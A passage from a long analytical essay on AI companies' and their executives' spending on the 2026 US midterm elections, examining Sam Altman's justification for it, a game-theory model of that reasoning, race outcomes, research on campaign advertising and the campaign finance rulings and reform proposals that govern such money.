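| Senior executives' money to the rival AI networks | $25 million from Greg and Anna Brockman | $1 million from Amodei |
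| Employees' direct contributions to March 2026 | More than $300,000 | More than $880,000 |

Anthropic is the larger donor to national political groups if only company money is counted. Including executives' money adds the Brockmans' $25 million, which is more than eleven times what Amodei and his five colleagues gave to the Public First super PAC. An equal standard requires using the same method for both companies, so it would be inconsistent, for example, to treat Brockman's gift as purely personal and Amodei's as Anthropic's. Journalists sometimes made the opposite mistake, attributing Brockman's money to OpenAI while overlooking the condition on Anthropic's gift.

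Altman was right that critics should apply one standard to both companies. But that standard does not favour OpenAI, because its president made the largest gift to either network by any leader of the two companies.

### A two-player example

The prediction can be modeled with game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two AI companies, A and B, must each decide whether to spend on an election. Spending costs 2 units. If both spend, their efforts cancel out and Congress writes neutral rules, just as it would if neither had spent. If only one spends, that company gets slightly friendlier rules, worth 1 unit, and the other faces hostile rules that leave it 5 units worse off.

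| | B does not spend | B spends |
|---|---|---|
| A does not spend | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −5, B: −1 |
| A spends | A: −1, B: −5 | A: −2, B: −2 |

Both companies like the top-left result best. If A is sure that B will hold back, A should hold back too, because 0 is better than −1. If A is sure that B will spend, A should spend, because −2 is better than −5. The same reasoning applies to B.

Usually A can't be sure whether B will spend. If A judges the probability to be *p*, holding back gives it an average result of −5*p*, while spending gives it −2*p* − (1 − *p*), or −1 − *p*. Spending is better whenever *p* is above one quarter. So A may spend because it sees a 30% chance that B will, even though it thinks B will most likely hold back. If B reasons the same way, each loses 2 units and neither gets better rules.

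Game theorists call this an assurance game because each side would hold back if it had a credible assurance that the other would too. The term fits Altman's wording, which was that OpenAI would spend only if its competitors did.

If the friendlier rules were worth 4 units instead of 1, a company that spent alone would come out 2 units ahead. The companies would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would spend regardless of what it expected the other to do, though both would be better off if neither spent. A company in that position could not honestly describe its spending as fighting back, since it would spend even if its rival had given nothing.

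Leading the Future's donors gave money when no comparable election network opposed them. They may have thought friendlier rules were worth the expense whatever anyone else did, which would put them in the prisoner's dilemma. Or they may have expected the well-funded safety movement to enter elections soon and decided not to wait. The public record does not show which motive they had, but only the second resembles the one Altman gave.

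### What the example assumes

Both versions assume that spending affects the rules. If it doesn't, being outspent does a company no harm, and a company that spends loses 2 units. Altman came close to this view in the October interview with Politico. In ИноСМИ's *Полное отсутствие понимания* (2026), a Russian translation, he says that AI developers' spending on midterm campaigns is clearly not working, and that many people in the industry show no understanding of what worries the public. If that is right, OpenAI had little to fear from a rival's spending. But Altman may have changed his mind between June and October, and a campaign can frighten legislators even if it fails to improve the industry's image.

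Spending can also provoke more spending. Public First Action's organisers attributed the $20 million they raised in ten days to attacks by the other side, and Transformer reported that some candidates found Leading the Future's support harder to accept because voters disliked corporate influence. In the example, one company's spending merely cancels the other's, but in the actual campaign a large gift to one network seems to have helped its opponents raise money.

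The example also gives the companies opposite aims. That was roughly accurate in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to block state AI laws and Anthropic did not. By autumn 2026 their positions were much closer. Both supported the Illinois audit bill and wanted federal testing of the most capable models. According to ИноСМИ, OpenAI's lobbyists were increasingly following Anthropic in backing new safety requirements, and Altman had recently agreed with Amodei on the need to slow AI development.

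Altman and Anthropic still disagreed about how much harm to tolerate. Altman said that the world should accept some bad effects, such as fraud and misuse, in return for AI's benefits and people's freedom to make their own decisions. He also warned that overly strict limits could leave a few companies, or one country, with too much power. Anthropic wanted governments to be able to block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

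A has less reason to spend against B when the two partly agree. If A would lose only 1 unit under the rules B wants, instead of 5, A should not spend even when B does, because losing 1 is better than losing 2. OpenAI's move towards Anthropic's positions therefore weakened the case for spending against Anthropic's allies.

The last large simplification is that the example has only two players. Andreessen Horowitz, Meta and Innovation Council Action were all spending in support of lighter or nationally uniform rules. A company with allies like these can hold back while they oppose its rivals. In the example, it would get the neutral rules without spending the 2 units.

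### Whether the argument fits OpenAI and Altman

Neither OpenAI nor Altman behaved as the prediction recommends, since both held back although Anthropic and its employees were already giving.

Altman's best defence is that he was claiming a right to spend, and he could have good reasons not to use it. In the Chinese text from Sina Finance, he says that OpenAI must have the *ability* to fight back. Reporters would have treated a large gift from him as OpenAI's, two days after the company had said that no outside group spoke for it. His money would also have made little difference, because Leading the Future already had more than $75 million. He could decline to donate for these reasons and still want rules that would stop everyone from spending.

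Altman said that "we" must be able to fight back, but OpenAI insisted that Brockman's gift was personal and that the company had no say in Leading the Future. The case against Altman is that these positions conflict. OpenAI's need to fight back is no reason to excuse a purely personal gift, and if the gift was instead OpenAI fighting back, the company's statement of 1 June was misleading. Pixel Envy called the distinction between an executive's personal and business involvement "wafer-thin" when a super PAC reflects the interests of the company he runs.

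OpenAI also stood to gain from the arrangement. While Brockman and the investors were paying, the company could oppose money in politics, keep its own name out of the FEC's records and still benefit from whatever the network achieved. This does not prove that anyone planned it, and the network brought OpenAI trouble as well as help. But OpenAI gave up much less by abstaining than a company without such allies would have.

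The defence shows that Altman did not contradict himself, but it relies on the fairness claim alone. He never explained why rivals would not write the rules for OpenAI while it held back from spending. The most likely explanations are that he doubted the money would have much influence or knew that others were supplying it.

Events that summer also fitted the prediction poorly. Within seven weeks of Altman's remarks, Public First Action announced its $80 million, Amodei's gift became public and Anthropic doubled its own contribution. If OpenAI's leaders had been convinced that they had to match their rivals, they would have given more. Instead, Brockman dropped his second gift. Objections from OpenAI's own staff had made giving harder, a difficulty Altman did not mention when he talked about fighting back.

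## What the AI industry's money achieved in the 2026 elections

Super PACs focused on AI spent about $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in 2026, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The figure comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the technology writer Molly White. The money came from both sides of the argument over AI regulation, and about a third of it went into one New York primary in which the two sides opposed each other. In 2025, the advertising tracker AdImpact forecast that political advertising for the whole election cycle would total $10.8 billion, more than 130 times as much.

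### What the totals include

White counted independent spending for or against federal candidates, in primaries and the general election, that committees had reported to the FEC by 3 November. The count leaves out employees' donations to candidates and most advertising by nonprofits such as Build American AI. It also leaves out state races, where AI money had passed $20 million by August, most of it from Meta and Google. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) took that figure from the Tech Oversight Project.

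Sledge counted only Leading the Future and Public First, and found that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries. The rest of the $79 million, about $28 million, includes primary spending by smaller AI groups as well as the industry's general-election spending.

By White's count, $50.2 million of the spending helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. These totals are poor evidence that the industry preferred Democrats, because the tracker counts an attack on one Democrat in a primary as help for Democrats, since a rival Democrat benefits. The New York primary accounts for about $27 million of the Democratic total. Without it, the spending that helped Democrats falls to about $23 million, less than the amount that helped Republicans.

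### The primary in New York's 12th district

The 12th district lies in Manhattan and is so Democratic that whoever wins the primary can expect to win the seat. Jerrold Nadler was retiring after more than 30 years in Congress. The candidates to replace him included two members of the State Assembly, Alex Bores and Micah Lasher, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President John F. Kennedy.

Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would oppose him. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reports that the industry had spent more than $2.4 million on defeating him by early April. By the vote on 23 June, the network had spent more than $8.1 million. One early advertisement attacked Bores for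 having worked at Palantir, a data company that serves the immigration authorities, and did not mention AI regulation.

Public First and several smaller super PACs that favour stricter AI rules supported Bores, and together they outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, put all outside spending on the race at more than $40 million, which made it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. At least $13 million therefore came from groups outside the AI dispute.

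Three totals for the AI industry's money were in circulation, the largest of which comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Total | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | About $8.1 million | About $13.2 million (by subtraction) | $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
| Sataua | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | About $23 million | The same two networks |
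| Rogelberg | $8 million | $19 million | $27 million | Leading the Future and all super PACs for stricter AI rules |

The $27 million total is higher than the $23 million one because it includes money from supporters of Bores outside Public First. The gap between the two lower totals is harder to explain, because both cover the same networks. They may include different committees under Public First.

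White's figures support the highest total. They show $105.6 million in cryptocurrency and AI money across three races, this primary and the Senate contests in Ohio and Nebraska. Ohio took $64.2 million and Nebraska about $14.1 million, which leaves about $27 million for New York. Rogelberg's article attributes the whole sum to "two AI companies", but neither company is known to have paid for any of it with its own money.

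Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second and Schlossberg a distant third. In his victory speech Lasher told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and he promised to pursue the same AI agenda as Bores. Leading the Future had kept Bores out of Congress, but the winner also supported AI regulation. Public First and its allies had spent more and lost. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that these groups had wanted to be able to say they "elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

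It is unclear whether the attacks defeated Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Axios that the backlash to them had lifted Bores "to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat" (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). He also pointed out that Leading the Future had not celebrated the result. Asked about it, Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who support a national framework for AI.

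Calvin's view is plausible, although he was on Bores's side of the argument and Leading the Future may have kept quiet to avoid annoying Lasher. The attacks gave Bores, a little-known assemblyman, national attention, and they were a large part of why other groups spent $19 million on him. The race was so close that even a small effect could have decided it, but the vote count doesn't show whether the attacks helped or hurt him.

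### The retreat to safe seats

Leading the Future spent sparingly after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general-election races, and its network still had $34 million in the bank. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general-election races. That is roughly $3 million, based on the two main networks' known spending of at least $58 million by then.

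Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million left, according to WIRED figures cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

Sledge attributes the retreat to the public's dislike of AI. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout".

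The network may have spent most of its money by the summer simply because money has more effect in primaries, regardless of what voters thought of AI. In most districts one party nearly always wins, so its primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and a sum that would go unnoticed in a Senate race can dominate a primary. That does not explain why the network left $20 million unspent. It may have run out of candidates who wanted its help, or it may have been saving the money to impress the next Congress.

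### The Senate race in South Carolina

Leading the Future made one large exception, spending $4.8 million through its Republican arm, American Mission, and its data-centre super PAC, Building the Future, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. A few days before the vote, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put her support from pro-AI groups at $4.5 million, more than three times any other candidate's.

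Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. South Carolina had not elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1998.

Press reports described the $4.8 million as the AI industry's biggest bet on a competitive general election, but part of it paid for Graham's primary runoff, which she won. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives a lower total for the two contests, nearly $4.1 million. The counts may include different amounts of Building the Future's spending.

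Graham's connection to AI money may have contributed to her defeat, and Andrews evidently thought it was worth advertising. But the national swing to the Democrats was large enough that it could have defeated her even if data centres had not been an issue. Republicans also lost Senate races in Kansas, Iowa, Texas and Maine, where White lists no spending by Leading the Future, and Democrats won control of both chambers. Surveys could separate the two causes by comparing voters who had heard the nickname with similar voters who had not.

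### The votes on data centres

Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same day, according to Stan. Ballot measures are a better test of opinion on AI infrastructure than a Senate race because they have no candidates or party labels. They are still an imperfect test, since opponents usually force such votes where they expect to win.

Rouhandeh cites a CNN poll from September in which more than 75% of respondents had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, and reports that seven in ten Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) concluded that anger over data centres had helped Democrats in key races.

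### Why a win rate misleads

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC network that Leading the Future copied, said after the election that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, divided those races by how close they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

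Fairshake won 84 of the 92 races, or 91%, but a super PAC can get a high win rate by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. Of those races, 74 were easy and 18 were competitive. If Fairshake's money had changed no votes and it had picked sides in the competitive races by coin toss, it would have expected to win the 74 easy races and 9 of the others, for a total of 83, or 90%.

AI groups chose their races in much the same way. White rated 105 of the 171 contests in which AI and crypto super PACs spent money as safe bets. Those contests took only 18% of the dollars, so they raised the win rate a lot for little money. This is a reason to discount favorable reports from early in the year, such as Shaw's in April that the AI groups had won nearly all the races they had funded. A few weeks earlier, the AI and crypto industries had spent nearly $20 million on primaries in Illinois and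 mostly lost, Brown (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*. More than half of that money went to crypto's failed $10.3 million campaign against Juliana Stratton, so the Illinois result was mainly a defeat for crypto.

The table is a rough count based on the tallies by White and Sataua, covering only AI money in contested general elections. Alliance for a Better Future, in the last row, is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks.

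| Race | Group | What it spent | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | No |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | No |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in her primary | No |
| North Carolina 1st | Guardrails Alliance | $612,000 against Buckhout | Yes |
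| Florida 25th | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Yes |
| Florida 25th | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | No |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican), in his primary | No |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Yes |
| Colorado 8th | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Yes |
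| Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | About $2.1 million for four Republicans | No, in all four |

Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of its four races, and about 4% of the $6.2 million it spent on them backed the winner. Public First was on the winning side in two of four, and about a third of its $2.7 million backed winners. The list is not complete, and a few races were still too close to call when White and Sataua published. Some of the money was spent to help Buckhout and Marques win their primaries, which they did.

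The recalculated win rates are fairer than the headline rates, but they mostly reflect which party each group supported. AI groups spent money to help ten Republicans in these races, and nine lost. The same spending would have looked wise in a year when Republicans won the close seats.

White found that AI and crypto super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million on the winning side. But $64 million of the losing money was crypto's spending in the Ohio Senate race, so the comparison shows little about AI.

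### How far advertising moves votes

Election results can't show what the money achieved, because super PACs choose which races to spend it on. They back strong candidates, who tend to win, and sometimes allies in trouble, who tend to lose. One way around this is to compare repeat races between the same two candidates, whose personal appeal stays roughly constant while their budgets change. Steven Levitt did this for House races in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994) and found that spending had an extremely small effect on the result, whichever candidate did it.

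Researchers can avoid the problem by running experiments that choose at random who receives a campaign's message. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 such experiments in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). Most tested mail, phone calls or visits to voters' homes. Their best estimate was that campaign contact had no effect on whom people voted for in a general election. Contact early in a campaign sometimes changed minds, but the change faded before election day.

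The evidence on television is less discouraging for advertisers. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (2018), by Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti, compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, which saw different numbers of presidential advertisements. An advantage of one standard deviation, a large but not extreme lead in advertising, widened a candidate's margin by about half a percentage point. *The Small Effects of Political Advertising Are Small Regardless of Context, Message, Sender, or Receiver* (2020), by Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck, reported 59 experiments run during the 2016 presidential campaign, in which about 34,000 people watched advertisements or a placebo. The average effect on vote choice was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

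Presidential candidates are unusually well known, so these studies probably understate the effect of advertising in congressional races. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found much larger effects in races below the presidential level in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), which covered elections from 2000 to 2018. Still, Graham lost by 4.4 points, almost nine times the half-point effect that Spenkuch and Toniatti estimated. Even if advertising works several times better in a Senate race, $4.8 million was unlikely to win her the race.

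Timing also matters. In early 2006, Alan Gerber and colleagues persuaded Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to randomize when and how heavily his advertisements ran in most of the state's media markets. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011) reports that the heaviest advertising raised his support by around five points, but most of the gain had gone a week later.

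Most voters in a general election know which party they will support before they see an advertisement, but primary voters have to choose among candidates from the same party and often know little about them. Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primaries and in votes on ballot measures, although far fewer experiments have tested this. If this is right, the AI networks spent most of their money where it was most likely to work.

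In a Texas primary, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a lawyer seeking the seat of a retiring Republican congressman, and The Texas Tribune (2026) credits the spending with helping him win the nomination. He might have won anyway, but that much advertising could plausibly matter in a race with no incumbent. The Bores primary was a poor test of whether advertising has a similar effect, because voters there saw heavy advertising from both sides.

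Attack advertisements by outside groups can also become less effective when people learn about the groups' donors. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky found this in *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), after showing people one such advertisement and giving some of them information about the donors. This gives an AI super PAC a reason to choose a name that doesn't mention AI, such as Think Big or Jobs and Democracy, and it helps to explain why Andrews worked so hard to tie Graham to the industry.

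### Whether the money works by frightening legislators

Even in the races the AI groups lost, their spending may have served as a warning to legislators. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the groups' strategies were partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that legislators who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input could expect an attack, while Public First signaled that they could expect help.

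In *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (2013), Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan model an interest group that can reward a candidate for supporting it and threaten to fund her opponent if she doesn't. If the threat works, the group never has to carry it out, so public records of its contributions show only a small part of its influence. The model predicts that groups with a narrow interest will give mainly to candidates who are sure to win, and Chamon and Kaplan found this pattern in House elections from 1984 to 1990. AI super PACs' spending in safe seats also fits the prediction, but the super PACs may simply have wanted to be on good terms with the winners.

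The threat of a super PAC attack can influence legislators even if it isn't very credible. For example, a legislator might see a 10% chance that a super PAC will attack her if she sponsors an AI bill, and believe that an attack would cut her chance of re-election by 10 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would then lower her chance of re-election by one percentage point on average. That is a small risk to take for a bill she cares about, but it may be enough to make her drop one she doesn't. If she thinks an attack would win her publicity and donations, as it did for Bores, the threat may even encourage her to sponsor the bill.

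To show deterrence, a researcher would need evidence that legislators changed their behavior. The researcher could compare members whom a super PAC could realistically threaten, such as those facing a contested primary, with retiring members, who had nothing to fear. If the threat deterred members, sponsorship of AI bills should have fallen more in the threatened group after Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Successive drafts of a bill could also help show deterrence, if sponsors removed the parts the network disliked soon after it started spending nearby. A general fall in the number of bills would be much weaker evidence, since lobbying or a change in party control could also cause one.

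Without a comparison of that kind, the evidence is anecdotal, and most of the public anecdotes suggest that deterrence failed. On the night he won, Lasher promised to regulate AI, even though he had seen what happened to Bores. In Utah, the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He publicly defied the administration for months and won his race for the state Senate in June, Axios reported. These examples are biased, however, because reporters notice politicians who stand up to an industry and rarely hear about bills that nobody dared to introduce.

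The crypto industry's longer record is ambiguous. After Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase boasted that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career". The next year Congress passed the industry's stablecoin bill with the votes of more than 100 House Democrats. Some of them may have feared the industry, but others may have liked the bill or wanted the industry's support.

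Then Brown ran again in 2026 and won, despite $64 million in crypto spending against him and for his opponent. White argues that legislators now have much less reason to be scared. Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026) quotes a Politico report that crypto lobbyists trying to make peace with Democrats had met "a wall of resentment". The AI industry's donors could see that a failed threat leaves an angry opponent in office, and they still had to decide what to do with the $20 million Leading the Future had left.

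### Altman's view in October

In an interview a month before the vote, Altman said the industry's election spending was clearly not working. Politico published the interview on 4 October, according to *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) in the Daily Beast. Altman also tried to distance himself from the Silicon Valley investors who were spending heavily to block strict rules, including through Leading the Future, according to the translation by ИноСМИ.

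That was a change of tone from June, when he had defended donors in his industry. The two remarks do not contradict each other, because in June Altman was talking about protection from rivals, and in October about the public's opinion of AI. A company could fail to make AI popular and still stop a competitor from getting the rules it wanted.

His October standard was also hard for election advertising to meet. The super PACs were mainly trying to elect particular people, and the Palantir advertisement against Bores was very unlikely to make anyone like AI more. Leading the Future's donors could reply that they wanted a friendlier Congress and should be judged on whether they got one.

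But Altman knew more in October than he had on 3 June. Bores had lost to another supporter of AI regulation, OpenAI's employees had started funding the other side, and Brockman had dropped his second gift. OpenAI was also moving closer to Anthropic on safety rules, so it had less use for a super PAC network that opposed most of them. Altman may have changed his mind because of the evidence, or he may have found it easier to criticise the spending once it had embarrassed his company.

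The votes on data centres soon supported Altman's view of public opinion. Late on election night he posted that "people should always be in control of the future" and that this requirement should ultimately constrain AI progress (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Makes Weird Tweet After Bruising Midterm Results*). The donors' own measure of success was whether Congress would write the rules they paid for, which could not be tested until the new members took their seats in January 2027.

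## What taking money out of politics would require

Altman said he would love to see money out of politics and that it would be "a great thing to happen", according to Everhem. He did not say how to do it. No public record shows him or OpenAI backing any specific campaign finance reform, then or since. Bernie Sanders, whom he had just met, has long supported a constitutional amendment on political spending, but they talked about public ownership of AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking*. OpenAI's policy agenda of the same day proposed disclosure rules for some AI-generated political advertising. These rules would let voters know how a campaign made an advertisement but would not limit spending on it.

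The most direct method would be a law limiting how much anyone may spend on elections. Since 1976 the Supreme Court has held that such a law would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

### How the courts removed the limits

In 1974, after the Watergate scandal, Congress barred people from giving a federal candidate more than $1,000 per election, or independently spending more than $1,000 a year on advertisements for or against one. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on gifts and struck down the limit on independent spending.

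The Court reasoned that almost every way of reaching the public costs money, so capping spending limits speech. It thought limits on gifts to candidates restricted speech less, because a small gift still expresses support and donors can pay for speech of their own. It also held that the government may limit large gifts to keep politicians from trading favours for them. The Court saw much less danger of this in independent spending, because a candidate who had no part in an advertisement may not want it. It rejected equality as a reason for limits, calling the idea of restricting some people's speech to strengthen the voices of others "wholly foreign to the First Amendment".

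Companies and unions still could not spend their own money on federal elections. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to offer a film attacking Hillary Clinton through video on demand before the 2008 primaries. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (January 2010), five of the nine justices ruled that the government may not ban political speech because the speaker is a corporation. They also went further than *Buckley*, holding that independent spending does not cause corruption or the appearance of it, and that influence over politicians or access to them is not corruption. Eight justices agreed that the law could require spenders to identify themselves.

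Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington applied this reasoning to groups that spend independently of candidates. Until then, a committee could accept only $5,000 a year from each person, even if it gave nothing to candidates. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, all nine judges held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, gifts that pay for it cannot either, so the government had no reason to limit them. Super PACs date from this decision. The government did not appeal, so the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether the Constitution protects unlimited gifts to super PACs.

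*Buckley* alone would have let Greg Brockman spend $25 million on his own advertisements. *Citizens United* would let OpenAI do the same with company money. *SpeechNow* let Brockman give his money to professionals who pooled it with other people's. Overturning *Citizens United*, the ruling that reformers attack most often, would therefore do little about billionaires who spend their own fortunes.

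The Court loosened the rules again on 30 June 2026, four weeks after Altman spoke. In *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. FEC* (*NRSC*), it struck down the limits on what a political party may spend in coordination with its candidates. Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) gives the old limits as $63,600 for most House races and up to $3.9 million for a Senate race in California. The 6–3 decision overruled a 2001 ruling that had upheld the same limits.

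Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that caps on individual gifts, disclosure and the rules against earmarking gifts to parties already guard against bribery. In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that parties could now pay campaigns' bills, letting a donor put up to $500,000 behind candidates instead of $7,000. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the ruling leaves the caps on gifts in place and that super PACs still may not coordinate with candidates.

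Kavanaugh's reasoning may hurt reformers more than the result does. He wrote that the government may not restrict campaign money to reduce "influence, ingratiation, gratitude, access, or the like". Most people who want money out of politics object to exactly those things. The government now has to justify a new limit as a way to prevent the exchange of money for official acts, which is much harder to show.

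### The main proposals

| Proposal | Main legal obstacle | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on a gift like the Brockmans' $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional amendment | None once ratified | Congress has not sent one to the states | Congress could cap it |
| Cap on gifts to super PACs (Maine) | *SpeechNow*, and *Citizens United* as lower courts read it | Blocked; appeal argued in July | A federal version would allow each donor $5,000 a year |
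| Redefining corporate powers (Montana, Hawaii) | *Citizens United* | Due to start in 2027; lawsuits against both laws | None, because individuals may still give |
| Public matching of small gifts | Few, since *Buckley* allowed public funding | Running in some states and cities | None |
| Wider donor disclosure | Few for large donors | No new federal law; some states have their own | None, because the super PAC already named them |

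A constitutional amendment is the only proposal that could cover every kind of political spending. The version that got furthest would have let Congress and the states set "reasonable limits" on raising and spending election money, and treat corporations differently from people. In September 2014 the Senate voted 54–42 for it, short of the 60 votes needed to end debate and the 67 needed to pass an amendment. An amendment also needs the support of two thirds of the House and ratification by 38 states. The majorities that Democrats won in November fall well short of two thirds, and any 13 states can block ratification. Such an amendment would only permit limits, so members of Congress would still have to write them for elections in which they are candidates.

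### Maine's cap on gifts to super PACs

Maine voters approved a cap on contributions to PACs by a wide margin in November 2024. It bars anyone from giving a PAC more than $5,000 a year for independent spending on state and local races, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine. Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig and his group Equal Citizens helped propose the cap, hoping that opponents would sue and the case would reach the Supreme Court.

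Lessig thinks that *SpeechNow* does not follow from *Citizens United*. He argues in *How the Supreme Court campaign finance ruling is altering Maine’s ongoing legal* (Davis, 2026) that a group's independence prevents a corrupt bargain over how it spends its money, but not one over a donor's gift to the group. Suppose a senator promises a donor a vote in return for $1 million to a friendly super PAC. The senator has sold the vote even if the super PAC knows nothing of the deal and spends the money without consulting anyone.

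A bribe can go to a group instead of a campaign. In 2023 a jury convicted Larry Householder, a former speaker of the Ohio House, over a scheme in which the power company FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid about $60 million to a 501(c)(4) nonprofit and obtained a $1.3 billion bailout for two nuclear plants. Householder secretly controlled the nonprofit, so its spending was not independent.

Two PACs sued over Maine's limits on contributions to super PACs, and in July 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked the law. She wrote that *Citizens United* "forecloses" such limits (Palanza, 2025, *Federal Judge Blocks Maine's New Limits on Super PAC Contributions*). A federal appeals court in Boston heard the appeal on 29 July 2026 (Miller, 2026, *Federal appeals court hears arguments over Maine limits on super PACs*). News reports since then mention no decision.

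The *NRSC* ruling made Lessig's case harder to win. Kavanaugh mentioned in passing that super PACs have "a First Amendment right to receive and spend unlimited money". The PACs' lawyer told the appeals court, "Game over." Lessig answered that *NRSC* was about spending, while Maine's law is about gifts. He is right that the remark decided nothing, because no super PAC was a party to *NRSC*, but the word "receive" suggests that the majority would vote against him.

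If he won, Congress could copy the cap, which would sharply limit the AI networks' fundraising. Leading the Future's main super PAC raised $75.8 million, almost all of it from four people. Under a $5,000 cap, it would have needed about 15,000 donors to raise that much. Those four people could still buy advertisements under their own names, which *Buckley* protects.

### Montana's redefinition of corporations

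Montana tried a different argument with Initiative 194, which voters approved on 3 November by 65% to 34%. The initiative is framed as a change to the powers that the state grants to corporations, unions, nonprofits and other "artificial persons", rather than as a limit on speech. Its new list of powers leaves out spending money on elections. An organisation that spends anyway loses the privileges of its legal status, such as the protection of its owners from its debts. PACs, individuals and news reporting are exempt (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Montana voters take on Citizens United with a ballot initiative*).

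Tom Moore of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, devised the theory. He argues that a corporation exists only because a state creates it, and that no court has ever held that a state must give corporations the power to spend on politics. "It's not regulation; it's redefinition," he told Osmonbekov. Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, replied that the Supreme Court "isn't engaged in a semantic game", and that a state cannot make a company give up constitutional rights in exchange for incorporation.

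Smith's argument is probably stronger under current law. The Supreme Court has long been suspicious of governments that offer a benefit on condition that the recipient gives up a right. In 2012 it struck down Montana's 1912 ban on corporate spending. Moore is right that nobody has tested his exact question, but courts usually look at what a law does, and this one stops the same spending as the old ban. The initiative also covers federal elections, where federal campaign finance law generally overrides state rules, so courts could strike down that part even if they upheld the rest.

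Opponents, including the state Republican Party's central committee, sued on election night, 18 minutes before the Associated Press called the result (Buchanan, 2026, *After win at the ballot box, The Montana Plan draws legal challenge*). The party is not a corporation, but says the law would cut off company money that it uses to support candidates. Montana's attorney general has said he will not defend the measure (Ambarian, 2026, *AG Knudsen won't defend Montana political spending in federal court*), and the group behind it has asked to do so instead (O'Brien, 2026, *With AG out, group steps up to defend Mont. ban*). Unless a court intervenes, the measure takes effect on 1 January 2027.

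Hawaii's legislature passed a similar law, Act 11, in May, and it is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. *Act 11 lawsuit tracker* (Wing, 2026), published by a group that supports the law, reports that one judge is handling both lawsuits against it and had not ruled by 13 November. The law's defence is also uncertain because the attorney general's term ends on 7 December. *Will Hawaiʻi AG Defend New Rules On Money In Politics?* (Fukumoto, 2026) urges state senators to ask the nominated successor whether he will defend it.

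Even if both laws survive, Moore concedes that they are "not going to stop Elon Musk from writing a big fat check", but he expects them to stop donors from hiding behind nonprofits. A California law like Montana's would have stopped OpenAI from funding its children's safety coalition and Meta from paying for super PACs in state races, but the Brockmans could have kept donating.

### Public money and disclosure

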